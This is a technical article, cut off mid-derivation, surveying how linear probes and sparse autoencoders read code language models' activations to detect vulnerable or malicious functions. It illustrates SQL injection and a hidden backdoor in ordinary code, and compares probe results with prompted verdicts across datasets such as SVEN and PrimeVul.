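# Probing code language models for internal representations of vulnerable and malicious code

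## Vulnerable code, malicious code and how a model's activations are read

A large language model that reads source code turns it into long lists of numbers, its activations, before it outputs a single word. Probing means training a small classifier on those numbers, while the model itself stays unchanged, to find out what information they contain. Security researchers use the method to ask whether activations register that a piece of code is open to attack, or that someone wrote it to do harm. Part of the appeal is that a probe often beats the verdict the same model gives when a user simply asks it, a gap that Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, measured on Python code. It is harder to establish what the classifier has picked up. A short Python function, which looks up a user in a database by name, shows the difficulty:

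```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function inserts the caller's text directly into a command in SQL, the language programs use to communicate with databases. The query works as intended for the name `Ada`, but a caller who types `' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every user. An ordinary name such as `O'Reilly` also breaks the query, because its apostrophe closes the quotation. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for this flaw in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists parameterised queries among the remedies. With these, the program sends the command and the value separately, so the database never treats the value as part of the command.

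```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

The question mark is a placeholder. *Extract placeholders howto from sqlite3 tutorial*, a change to the documentation of Python's built-in database module, contains the same advice to always use placeholders instead of string formatting.

### What a detector could be tracking

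A classifier that gives the first version a high score and the second a low one may have learned a surface cue, a property of the text that correlates with the label but doesn't make the code dangerous. For example, the flawed version has plus signs next to an SQL keyword, and six quotation marks where the fix has two. Such cues can appear in safe code and be missing from vulnerable code. The expression `"SELECT * FROM " + "users"` joins strings but exposes nothing, because no outsider controls either half. Python's f-strings can put the caller's text into the query without a plus sign, and the result is just as exploitable.

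The classifier may instead track functional danger, meaning the harm the code can cause or permit when it runs, regardless of how it is written. In this example, the danger depends on whether outside text can reach the database as a command. Renaming the variables does not affect this, but code that the classifier never sees can. If every caller passes names from a fixed list, the flawed function poses no danger. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) checked samples from existing datasets by hand and found functions that nobody could judge in isolation, because the flaw spanned several functions.

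The remaining candidate is malicious intent, the author's purpose to cause harm. A programmer could write the three flawed lines by mistake, or an attacker could write the same lines in order to come back later and empty the table. A model that receives only the function computes the same activations in both cases, so any classifier that uses those activations must give both the same score. Any evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere in the input, such as a comment, a commit message, an attempt at disguise, or an operation with no innocent use. Intent is also harder to test than danger, because running a program does not show why someone wrote it.

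### Vulnerable, backdoored and malicious code

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, damaging confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition does not depend on purpose, so the flawed lookup function is vulnerable code regardless of who wrote it or why.

Malicious code does the harm itself. If the lookup function also sent each row to a server its author controlled, running the program would leak the data without any further attacker. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, describe malicious code as purposefully crafted to carry out unauthorised behaviour. One of their examples, a Python package called Easyfuncsys, takes a file from the user's device, extracts the token information and sends it to a remote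 server. Stealing information and executing commands were especially common in their collection, and more than half of the malicious code did several harmful things at once.

Backdoored code contains a deliberately hidden way to gain access or trigger harmful behaviour. For example, someone could backdoor the fixed lookup function by adding a line that returns the entire table whenever the name equals `k7-maintenance`. The query keeps its placeholder, so a check for SQL injection finds nothing. The categories overlap, which makes data hard to label. The tired and hostile programmers' identical copies of the flawed function are both vulnerable, but the hostile programmer's copy is arguably also a backdoor. The CVE rules allow some overlap too. They forbid counting general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, but a product that somebody has modified to add a backdoor may count as one.

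Most labels in this field come from two catalogues. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists types of flaw, such as CWE-89 (SQL injection) and CWE-125 (reading past the end of a buffer). CVE, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, lists individual disclosed vulnerabilities in real products. Authorised organisations, many of them the products' suppliers, assign the CVE numbers. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, is CVE-2014-0160. The lookup function falls under CWE-89 but has no CVE number, because no product shipped with it. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) records a CWE type for CVE entries, and many datasets take their weakness types from these records.

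### From source text to activations

A language model receives code as a sequence of tokens rather than as lines or a syntax tree. A tokeniser produces the tokens by cutting the text into words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, typically a few thousand numbers long, and passes the vector through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

In a transformer, the design that all the models here share, each layer makes two kinds of contribution. Attention heads move information between tokens, so that the vector at the closing quotation mark can come to hold something about the variable `name` a few tokens earlier. Blocks of neurons then transform each token's vector separately. Neither step overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream:

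$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + \text{output of the heads} + \text{output of the neurons}$$

The vector $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the activation of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and it is the raw material for nearly everything that follows.

Most current models read from left to right. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) defines the state at step $t$ in terms of the current token and all earlier states, not later ones. The two lookup functions have the same text through `WHERE name =`, so their activations are identical up to that point, and only activations at later tokens can distinguish the two versions. The activations at the last token can depend on the whole function.

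A model produces one vector for each token in a function, often hundreds in total, but a simple classifier takes only one, so the vectors must be pooled. Pooling can average them, take the largest value in each coordinate, keep only the last token's vector, or weight the vectors using weights learned with the rest of the classifier (attention pooling). The choice matters because a flaw may occupy a single line. Averaging dilutes the signal from that line with those from all the harmless lines. Taking the maximum can preserve a strong response to the flaw, but it can also pick up a stray response elsewhere.

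### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the pooled activation, $w$ is a vector with one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $p$ can serve as an estimated probability that the code is vulnerable. During training, an optimiser leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for functions labelled "vulnerable" and low for functions labelled otherwise. It usually also penalises large weights to discourage memorising.

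If activations had only two numbers, a probe could have $w = (1.5,\ 0.5)$ and $b = -1$. If the flawed lookup function has the activation $(2, -1)$, the weighted sum is $3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$ and $p$ is about 0.82. If the fixed version has $(1, -1)$, the sum is 0 and $p$ is 0.5. Because $b$ shifts both sums equally, only the direction $w$ affects which version scores higher, but $b$ does affect whether either score crosses a threshold.

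Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, argue that a more complex probe could assemble an answer from weak, scattered signals, in which case its success would reveal little about how the model organises the information. A linear probe, by contrast, works only if the property already lies along some direction in the activations. Even so, a good score shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. The score also doesn't establish whether $w$ tracks danger or a feature that often accompanies it, such as quotation marks.

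Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from the other end. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a general model from the company Anthropic, using the residual stream at the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features. With slightly simplified symbols, their encoder computes a strength $f_i$ for every feature $i$, and their decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

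$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + c_i), \qquad \hat{h} = a + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets a feature be fully off. The vectors $e_i$ and $d_i$ and the constants $c_i$ and $a$ are all learned, and $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ contributes. The list of strengths $f_i$ is the sparse code: most entries are zero for any given token. Training minimises

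$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \|d_i\|$$

The reconstruction term on the left penalises the distance between the original activation and its copy. The sparsity term on the right penalises every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Each $f_i$ is multiplied by the length of $d_i$ because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the directions to match. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The copies accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so an analysis of the features alone misses whatever is in the rest.

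This training uses no labels. Afterwards, researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and propose a description. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well descriptions of selected features fitted the text, on a scale from 0 to 3. A feature's name is therefore a hypothesis. A feature that responds to the flawed lookup function might represent SQL injection, building strings by hand, or just SQL, and researchers can find out which by testing it on safe queries too.

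A probe suits a researcher who already knows which property to look for and has labelled examples of it, while an SAE is more useful for surveying what a model represents, including things nobody thought to label. Building a vulnerability detector from SAE features still requires labels, however, to choose which features to use.

### AUROC and paired win-rate

Plain accuracy is a poor yardstick for these detectors, because most code is safe. In the test set of PrimeVul, a dataset that Ding and colleagues built, 25,216 of 25,911 functions are benign. A detector that never raises an alarm would be right 97% of the time. Two other measures recur instead, and they can disagree sharply. Suppose a probe scores three flawed functions and their fixes as follows:

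| Function | Flawed version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The paired win-rate is the share of pairs in which the flawed version scores above its fix. Here it is three out of three, or 100%. Melo and colleagues call the same kind of measure "per-pair alignment".

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed function scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Three flawed functions and their three repaired versions give nine comparisons. If flawed function A scores above all three repaired versions, B above two and C above one, the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67. In this example, the probe scores each flawed function above its own repaired version, but no single threshold separates all the flawed functions from all the repaired ones. A threshold of 0.55 flags A and B, but it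 misses C and wrongly flags the repaired version of A.

The AUROC can also be higher than the paired win-rate. If the flawed versions scored 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40 and their fixes 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, the AUROC would be 0.89 (eight wins out of nine comparisons) and the paired win-rate would be 67% (two out of three). A win-rate also requires a fixed version of every flawed function, which a scanner does not have for unfamiliar code.

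### Datasets and models

SVEN is a small, good-quality dataset of 803 before-and-after pairs, which He and Vechev took from real security fixes on GitHub, in Python and C/C++, and inspected by hand. For instance, they rejected a commit that only renamed a directory, which an earlier dataset had filed under path traversal because its message contained the words "path" and "fix". Melo and colleagues describe SVEN as synthetic, which does not match He and Vechev's account. The dataset covers nine CWEs. SQL injection is the largest group, with 408 functions, all in Python and averaging 18 lines. The functions with out-of-bounds reads are all in C or C++ and average 188 lines, so a classifier trained on the whole dataset could easily confuse weakness type with language or length.

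PrimeVul is much larger, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign C/C++ functions covering 140 CWEs. Ding and colleagues label a function vulnerable only if it is the only one a security commit changed, or if the NVD description points to it. They report that these two rules are 86% and 92% accurate, compared with 25% for the older BigVul dataset. PrimeVul also contains 5,480 pairs in which the flawed and fixed versions share at least 80% of their text. These pairs reduce surface cues because topic, author and style hardly differ within a pair. Some cues can remain, as the quotation marks in the lookup function show.

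*PreciseBugCollector* (Ye, Chen and Le Goues, 2023) presents PreciseBugs, a dataset of about 1.06 million bugs from 2,968 open-source projects. Only 12,602 are real bugs, taken from the NVD and from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service. A program injected the rest, most of which are ordinary faults unrelated to security. Melo and colleagues use 4,101 pairs of C code from the dataset, all from real fixes.

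Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built *PATCHEVAL* to test automatic repair. It contains 1,000 CVEs from 2015 to 2025 in Python, Go and JavaScript, across 65 CWEs. They separated the security edits from unrelated changes by hand, so each flaw comes with a clean fix, which makes the dataset convenient for probing too.

The usual source of malicious code is the PyPI Malregistry, a set of 2,035 malicious packages that Guo and colleagues gathered from the Python Package Index, the public repository for Python software, and from mirror servers that still held packages after their removal. Its labels apply to whole packages, whereas *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025) proposes a dataset that marks the harmful statements themselves. Guo and colleagues screened their material partly by looking for suspicious calls to network, file, process, encryption and execution functions, so the names of those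 calls are a surface cue that a detector could use. The packages also tend to be tiny, with two Python files on average. A credential stealer has no patched version, so researchers must compare it with an unrelated benign package, which will differ in much besides its purpose. Since every package in the set is deliberately harmful, a detector that separates them from ordinary software could be tracking danger or intent, and researchers cannot tell which from this set alone.

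A code model is a model trained mainly on source code, or a general model given further training on it. StarCoder2, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder are code models, as is Devstral, which was tuned for programming tasks. General models can process code because their training text also included a lot of it. Researchers use the label loosely. Wiryadi's five "code LLMs" include the general model Llama-3.1-8B, and the eight "code models" of Melo and colleagues include two general models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

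## Training a linear probe to detect vulnerable functions

A linear probe is quick to fit because it has only a few thousand weights. Most misleading results come from the steps before and after fitting, above all from using test functions that are too similar to the training functions.

### The procedure and its pitfalls

The researcher first collects vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. Without these pairs, a probe that only detected image parsing would score well if most of the vulnerable examples parsed image files and most of the safe ones did not. The pairs also contain equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, so guessing is 50% accurate.

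Each function then goes through the frozen model, and the researcher saves the activations. Both versions need the same preceding text, because it affects the code's activations. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) placed worked examples of vulnerable and safe code before each function, and the accuracy of their probes on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 68% to 79%. If the software cuts long functions at a fixed length and the flaw lies beyond the cut, the flawed and fixed versions produce identical activations but have opposite labels.

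The researcher next chooses which layer to read and how to pool the tokens. A model with 32 layers, four pooling rules and three settings for the weight penalty gives 384 candidate probes. If they all guessed at random, independently of one another, the best would still score about 62% by chance on a test set of 152 functions. The researcher therefore has to choose among them using only the training data, usually by cross-validation, which means dividing the training functions into five parts, training on four, scoring the fifth, and repeating until each part has been held out once. Pooling can matter more than the layer. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026), a detector that labels single C and C++ functions with about 60% accuracy, lost 4.2 percentage points when a plain average replaced learned attention pooling, but at most 1.5 points when it used one layer instead of four.

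The fitting itself is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The optimiser looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 - C\sum_i \big[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a vulnerable function and 0 for a fixed one, and $p_i$ is the probability that the probe assigns to "vulnerable". The sum grows when the probe is confidently wrong. A small $C$ gives the sum less influence, so the penalty on the weights dominates. The penalty is necessary because an activation holds thousands of numbers, while the training set often has only a few hundred functions. With more numbers than functions, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the training examples perfectly, even if somebody assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Accuracy on the training set is therefore worthless as evidence.

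A minimal version in Python, using the scikit-learn library, is short:

```python
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.model_selection import GroupKFold, cross_val_score
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline
from sklearn.preprocessing import StandardScaler

# X: one pooled activation per function; y: 1 = vulnerable, 0 = fixed
# repo: the project each function comes from
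probe = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(),
                      LogisticRegression(C=0.01, max_iter=1000))
scores = cross_val_score(probe, X, y, groups=repo,
                         cv=GroupKFold(5), scoring="roc_auc")
```

The pipeline recomputes the scaling for each round from the training parts alone, so no statistic from the test part leaks into the probe.

`GroupKFold` keeps each project entirely on one side of the split. One security commit often repairs several functions in the same way, for example by calling a new helper named `safe_join`. If those functions are divided between the training and test sets, the probe can classify them by detecting the helper instead of the vulnerability. The effect of separating projects depends on what the researcher has already separated. Lbath and Amini already kept all functions from one commit together, and separating whole projects lowered their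 accuracy by only 1.3 to 2.7 points. Testing on newer code lowered it more. Their best single-model detector was 66.2% accurate in cross-validation but 60.0% accurate on PrimeVul's test set, which contains newer code.

Even a probe that works on new projects may have learned to recognize only one kind of repair. For example, a probe trained only on SQL injection could be detecting the placeholders that repairs add to queries. The strictest of the usual tests therefore uses weakness types absent from training. A CVE can have several CWE labels, so the researcher has to check all of them for overlap. Some CWE types also contain others, which a comparison of labels alone would miss. It would count CWE-77 as new to a probe trained on CWE-78 (operating-system command injection), even though CWE-77 is the broader category that contains CWE-78.

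### Five models on real Python vulnerabilities

Wiryadi follows these steps most closely. He trained on the four weakness types in SVEN with substantial Python code: path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. For each of five models, he tried every layer, four pooling rules and three values of $C$. The best settings for every model included the strongest penalty and some form of maximum pooling. The pooling result fits the idea that a flaw shows up at a few tokens. The best layers ranged from 7 to 21, and none was far past the middle of its model.

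The first test used 152 SVEN functions from projects that were not in the training set. The probe's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.85, and its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 72% to 77%. When Wiryadi asked each model directly whether each function had a vulnerability, the accuracy was 49% to 52%.

The second test used the same probes, without retraining, on real Python vulnerabilities from PATCHEVAL whose CWE labels did not overlap with the training types. In 147 of these, the patch changed a single function, so each vulnerable function can be paired with its patched version.

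| Model | AUROC, SVEN | Probe accuracy, SVEN | Prompted accuracy, SVEN | Probe win-rate, unseen types | Chain-of-thought win-rate, unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.85 | 76% | 52% | 61% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.82 | 74% | 52% | 66% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.84 | 77% | 49% | 61% | 45% |
| Devstral-Small | 0.77 | 74% | 50% | 67% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.79 | 72% | 50% | 63% | 56% |

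The probes' win-rates of 61% to 67% are all significantly above 50%, but the effect is modest. At 61%, a probe ranks about 90 of the 147 pairs correctly, while random guessing would get 73 or 74 on average. AUROC on SVEN also poorly predicts performance on new weakness types, as Devstral had the lowest AUROC and the highest win-rate.

Wiryadi also scored 169 PATCHEVAL vulnerabilities that shared a weakness type with the training data. Some of their patches change several functions, so they should be compared with all 234 vulnerabilities of unseen types, on which the win-rates were 62% to 69%. For the two Qwen models, the win-rate was about ten points higher on familiar types, at 76% and 80%. For the other three models, it differed by three points or less. Much of what those three probes learned was therefore not specific to the four training types. It could be a general sign of vulnerability,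 but it could equally be something that many kinds of security patches have in common.

### Why the written verdict ties

When Wiryadi's models wrote a verdict, they gave the flawed function and its fix the same answer in 72% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt. They were right about both functions in only 1% to 13% of pairs. The two functions share nearly all their text, and a yes-or-no verdict can hide a small difference in the probabilities a model assigns. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.93 for the flawed function and 0.90 for the fix, it ranks them correctly but writes "yes" for both.

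Reading the probability of "yes" directly from the model's output layer avoids the ties but does not rank the pairs well. The win-rates were 34% to 50% with a plain question and 35% to 57% with a few worked examples in the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, raised them to between 45% and 58%. The probe still ranked more pairs correctly for every model, but its lead over chain-of-thought was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. Wiryadi used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs on which the two methods disagree, and a small difference is hard to establish with 147 pairs. The probe led by 3.4 points, or about five pairs, for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. It led by 16 points for DeepSeek-Coder, largely because that model's prompted ranking was worse than guessing. DeepSeek-Coder also failed to give a verdict more often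 than any other model.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran a larger comparison on C and C++. They scored 1,000 pairs with six open models, and used the win-rate for every method, counting ties as half a win:

| Method | Win-rate across six models |
|---|---|
| Written verdict after up to 32,768 tokens of output | 50–57% |
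| Probability of "yes" to a direct question | 45–55% |
| Linear probe on averaged activations | 81–82% |
| Linear classifier on weighted word counts, no language model | 73% |

The written verdicts here hardly distinguished vulnerable functions from their patched versions, even though they allowed far more room for reasoning than a bare yes or no, and the four Qwen3 models among the six used it. Of the 68 models whose written verdicts Cichoń and Dmitruk collected, 64 gave both versions of a function the same answer more often than they would have if the two answers were independent. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text shared by both versions determines the verdict and that the patch barely affects it.

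The word-count classifier reaches 73% using the same labels and project-based split as the probe, but its only input is how often each identifier and symbol occurs, with rare ones weighted more heavily. Most of the gap between the verdict and the probe therefore comes from training on labelled pairs, and a smaller part comes from the language model's activations. Wiryadi does not report such a baseline, so his results don't show how much of the probes' lead over prompting comes from the several hundred labelled functions that only the probes had. Function length also makes the C and C++ result harder to interpret, because fixes usually add code, and always labelling the shorter function as vulnerable beats every probe on these pairs.

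In Wiryadi's preliminary runs, probes scored at chance on the SVEN weakness types that consist mainly of C and C++ code. He leaves open whether this was due to the language, the number of examples or the kind of weakness. Cichoń and Dmitruk's 81% suggests that the language alone is unlikely to be the cause. They had more pairs than SVEN provides, which points to the number of examples, but part of their score may come from the length cue.

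### One probe for each weakness type

Yu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of SVEN's nine weakness types on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. They trained each probe on the last-token activations of 50 to 150 functions. Average accuracy rose with model size, from 69% for the 3B model to 79% for 7B and 82% for 14B. Prompting the same models with a description of the weakness and four labelled examples gave accuracies of 51%, 49% and 40%. The 14B model's low score when prompted is partly due to format, since more than a quarter of its replies contained no usable answer.

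Each probe has two versions, one trained on the full activations and one trained on activations reduced by principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses an activation to its 50 to 100 main directions of variation. The paper's main results and appendix are inconsistent about which set of scores used PCA, so the table gives both sets without labeling which is which.

| Weakness type | 3B | 7B | 14B |
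|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-22, path traversal | 80% / 60% | 90% / 80% | 70% / 80% |
| CWE-78, command injection | 70% / 70% | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | 70% / 60% | 90% / 90% | 90% / 100% |
| CWE-89, SQL injection | 80% / 80% | 80% / 90% | 100% / 100% |
| CWE-125, out-of-bounds read | 70% / 60% | 70% / 60% | 60% / 60% |
| CWE-190, integer overflow | 70% / 70% | 60% / 80% | 80% / 90% |
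| CWE-416, use of freed memory | 80% / 80% | 70% / 70% | 80% / 80% |
| CWE-476, null pointer dereference | 60% / 80% | 60% / 70% | 60% / 60% |
| CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | 70% / 60% | 70% / 80% | 70% / 80% |
| Average | 72% / 69% | 76% / 79% | 78% / 82% |

Every individual score is a multiple of 10%, which is consistent with a test set of only ten functions per type, five vulnerable and five safe. If so, one function changes the score by ten points, the perfect score for SQL injection represents ten correct answers, and a score of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Yu and colleagues also describe only random sampling for the split and don't mention separating projects, so functions from one repository could be in both the training and test sets.

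The averages over several types are more informative. On the 14B model, the four mainly Python types average 88% in one version and 93% in the other, while the five C and C++ types average 70% and 74%. Wiryadi also had difficulty with C and C++, and the possible explanations are the same. SVEN's C functions are much longer than its Python ones, and their flaws tend to depend more on sizes and the order of operations than on a single recognizable expression.

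Prompting results also vary by type of vulnerability and by model. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B labeled every function safe when prompted about integer overflow and use of freed memory, so it missed every vulnerable one. For SQL injection, it correctly labeled 99% of the vulnerable functions and 68% of the safe ones, a balanced accuracy of about 84%. On the same task, the 7B model correctly labeled 1% of the vulnerable functions and 69% of the safe ones, while its two probes were right 80% and 90% of the time. Yu and colleagues report no probe scores for the 32B model, so it is unknown whether a probe would have improved on its SQL injection result.

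### Which layers a detector needs

In *LPASS*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2025) wanted to shrink a vulnerability detector before training it. Their probes are small neural networks that predict two measures of a function's complexity. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through the code, and Halstead difficulty is based on its operators and operands. Both are easy to calculate from the text of the code, so training the probes requires no security labels. Wiryadi cites the work as an application of linear probes to vulnerability classification, but these probes are not linear and do not predict vulnerability.

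The method trains a probe at every layer, finds the layer where the complexity predictions are best overall, and deletes every layer above it. This removed 8 of 24 layers from BERT, an older language model, and 13 of 18 from Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues then fine-tuned the weights of the shortened models to identify the weakness type of C and C++ functions. BERT's accuracy fell by less than 0.5% on each of three datasets. With the same training settings for the full and shortened versions, Gemma's accuracy fell by 0.8% on one dataset and rose by 0.5% on another. Cutting two more layers from Gemma brought the loss to between 2.5% and 3%, while removing the same number of layers at random reduced accuracy far more.

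These results support the claim that a fine-tuned classifier can work without many of its upper layers, but they are weaker evidence about vulnerability. The PrimeVul sample in LPASS contains 162,887 functions across ten weakness types, although PrimeVul has only 6,968 vulnerable functions. LPASS treats a PrimeVul function as non-vulnerable only if it has no CWE tag, so most of its "vulnerable" examples are probably functions that PrimeVul labels benign. LPASS also splits the data randomly, so functions from one project can appear in both training and test data. Its F1 scores for telling vulnerable from non-vulnerable code are 95% to 99.5%, but the data has ten "vulnerable" functions for every non-vulnerable one. F1 combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that are flagged, so a detector that flags everything would score 95%.

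The best layer also differs across studies that train probes on vulnerability labels. Wiryadi selected early and middle layers. Lbath and Amini combined four layers between 38% and 85% of the model's depth. Yu and colleagues preferred the last block, but they judged it by how well its probes could guide code generation. The best depth seems to vary with the model, the pooling and the purpose of the probe, so a researcher has to search for it each time.

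### Predicting flaws in code not yet written

A probe can also use activations from before the model generates any code. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) gave three code models programming tasks and made tiny random changes to the instructions. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led DeepSeek-Coder-33B to leave out the check that stops an archive from writing files outside its target folder. Automatic tests then determined whether each resulting program worked and was secure. They trained a probe to predict these test results from the activation of the prompt's last token.

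The mean AUROC was about 0.70. It was 0.753 for weaknesses where the program must check or clean outside input, such as command injection (0.830), and 0.674 for those where safety depends on one setting, such as a cipher's key length. Sternfeld and colleagues, who sorted the weaknesses into these groups by hand, suggest that a model determines the overall structure of a function before it starts writing, including whether there will be a checking step, but determines a single parameter only on reaching it. They propose testing this by applying probes during the writing, which should recover the missing signal for settings, but they have not yet done so.

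This task differs from detecting a flaw in finished code, and the scores are not comparable with Wiryadi's. The label describes what the model will do next, and the activations come from a prompt that contains no vulnerable code. Sternfeld and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each combination of model, language and weakness, so variants of the same prompt were in both the training and the test data. The probes were not always linear, because the search also allowed small neural networks. The result shows that a prompt's activations help to predict which small variants will lead to vulnerable code, but it provides little evidence about prompts for new tasks.

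### Information a probe can recover and information the model uses

If a linear probe succeeds on unfamiliar projects, the activations contain a direction along which vulnerable functions tend to score higher than fixed ones. When Cichoń and Dmitruk shuffled the labels, the win-rate fell to between 42% and 50%, which confirmed that the method does not produce such scores by itself. These results do not show whether the model uses that direction when it writes a verdict or generates code.

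Their comparison gives some reason to suspect that the model doesn't use the probe's direction for its verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 95% of all functions and its verdicts ranked pairs no better than chance, while Qwen3-14B's verdicts were somewhat informative. Yet the probe scored about 82% on both models. Across 67 models, probe win-rates stayed between 76% and 83%, regardless of how good the verdicts were. If the verdicts depended heavily on this direction, models with better verdicts should also have better probe scores. This evidence is only correlational, however, and neither Wiryadi nor Cichoń and Dmitruk changed the activations along the direction to see whether the answers changed.

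Yu and colleagues did make such a change, but they tested its effect on code generation rather than on verdicts. When a probe indicated risk, they shifted the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B towards the "secure" side of the probe's boundary. The share of generated programs in which a static analyser found none of the main weaknesses rose from 76.8% to 84.3%, so the direction affects what the model writes. Shifting the activations the opposite way should have made the code less secure, but this also raised the share, to 80.4%. Yu and colleagues suspect that the corrections for different weaknesses partly cancelled out, since here they added all of them together at every step. Until someone tests these corrections separately, the experiment does not show that the model uses the direction as a measure of security.

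These scores also don't show which property the direction tracks. It could be the vulnerability itself, a surface cue such as a placeholder, or the habits of programmers who write careful code.

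## Ranking a flawed function above its fix versus judging one function alone

A probe that ranks flawed functions above their fixes may still be unable to tell whether a single function is flawed. Melo and colleagues tested both abilities by probing eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on C code from the datasets SVEN, PreciseBugs and DeltaSecommits, the last of which contains 1,618 pairs from real security fixes. A simple readout ranked the two versions of a function correctly in most pairs, but probes that judged functions one at a time were only modestly better than guessing.

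### Two scores from the same models

To rank the pairs, Melo and colleagues averaged the activations of the flawed training functions at one layer, did the same for the fixed functions, and rescaled the difference to length one:

$$u = \frac{\bar v - \bar s}{\|\bar v - \bar s\|}$$

Here $\bar v$ is the mean activation of the flawed functions and $\bar s$ is that of the fixed ones. A held-out pair counts as a win if the flawed version lies further along $u$, meaning $(v_i - s_i)\cdot u > 0$.

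The win-rate on DeltaSecommits was 87% to 88% from layer 3 to layer 23, and fell to 70% at layer 27. The other two datasets gave similar results. Averages over layers for groups of models were slightly lower, at 83% to 86%. The direction also stayed almost the same from layer to layer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.993 between layers 3 and 23 (identical directions have a similarity of 1).

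A direction computed from one family of flaws also ranked pairs from other families. The mean win-rate in these tests was 83.9%, although injection flaws reached only 70% to 75%. The direction therefore captures something largely common to different kinds of C vulnerability.

Melo and colleagues trained a logistic regression to label each function on its own as vulnerable or secure. Its AUROC peaked at 0.648 when they averaged over all tokens, which added 0.117 compared with reading only the last token. Keeping both versions of a function on the same side of the train–test split also helped, probably because a probe that has learned to label a function vulnerable will give its nearly identical fix the same label. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe, peaking at 0.635 to 0.644, so the linear boundary is unlikely to be the main problem.

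The models' activations separated types of weakness much better. Given two types, such as SQL injection and out-of-bounds writes, a probe on averaged activations distinguished their vulnerable functions with a median AUROC of 0.877. This task is easier because the functions do different things, such as building database queries or copying bytes into a buffer. When the types were closely related, as with several memory errors, the AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.72.

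Specialised training on code made almost no difference to how well probes judged isolated functions. After Melo and colleagues removed the effect of code length, the general model Qwen2.5-7B peaked at an AUROC of 0.654 and its code-specialised version at 0.657. All eight models scored between 0.641 and 0.657, including those with about twice as many parameters. If the probes depended on a sophisticated understanding of security, they should have scored higher on a better code model.

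### How both scores can hold

A probe can have both a win-rate of 87% and an AUROC of 0.65 if its scores vary much more between functions than between a flawed function and its fix. Suppose the score is the sum of a baseline $b$ that both versions of a function share, a shift $d$ that the flaw adds, and noise $e$ that differs between the versions.

$$\text{flawed} = b + d + e_1, \qquad \text{fixed} = b + e_2$$

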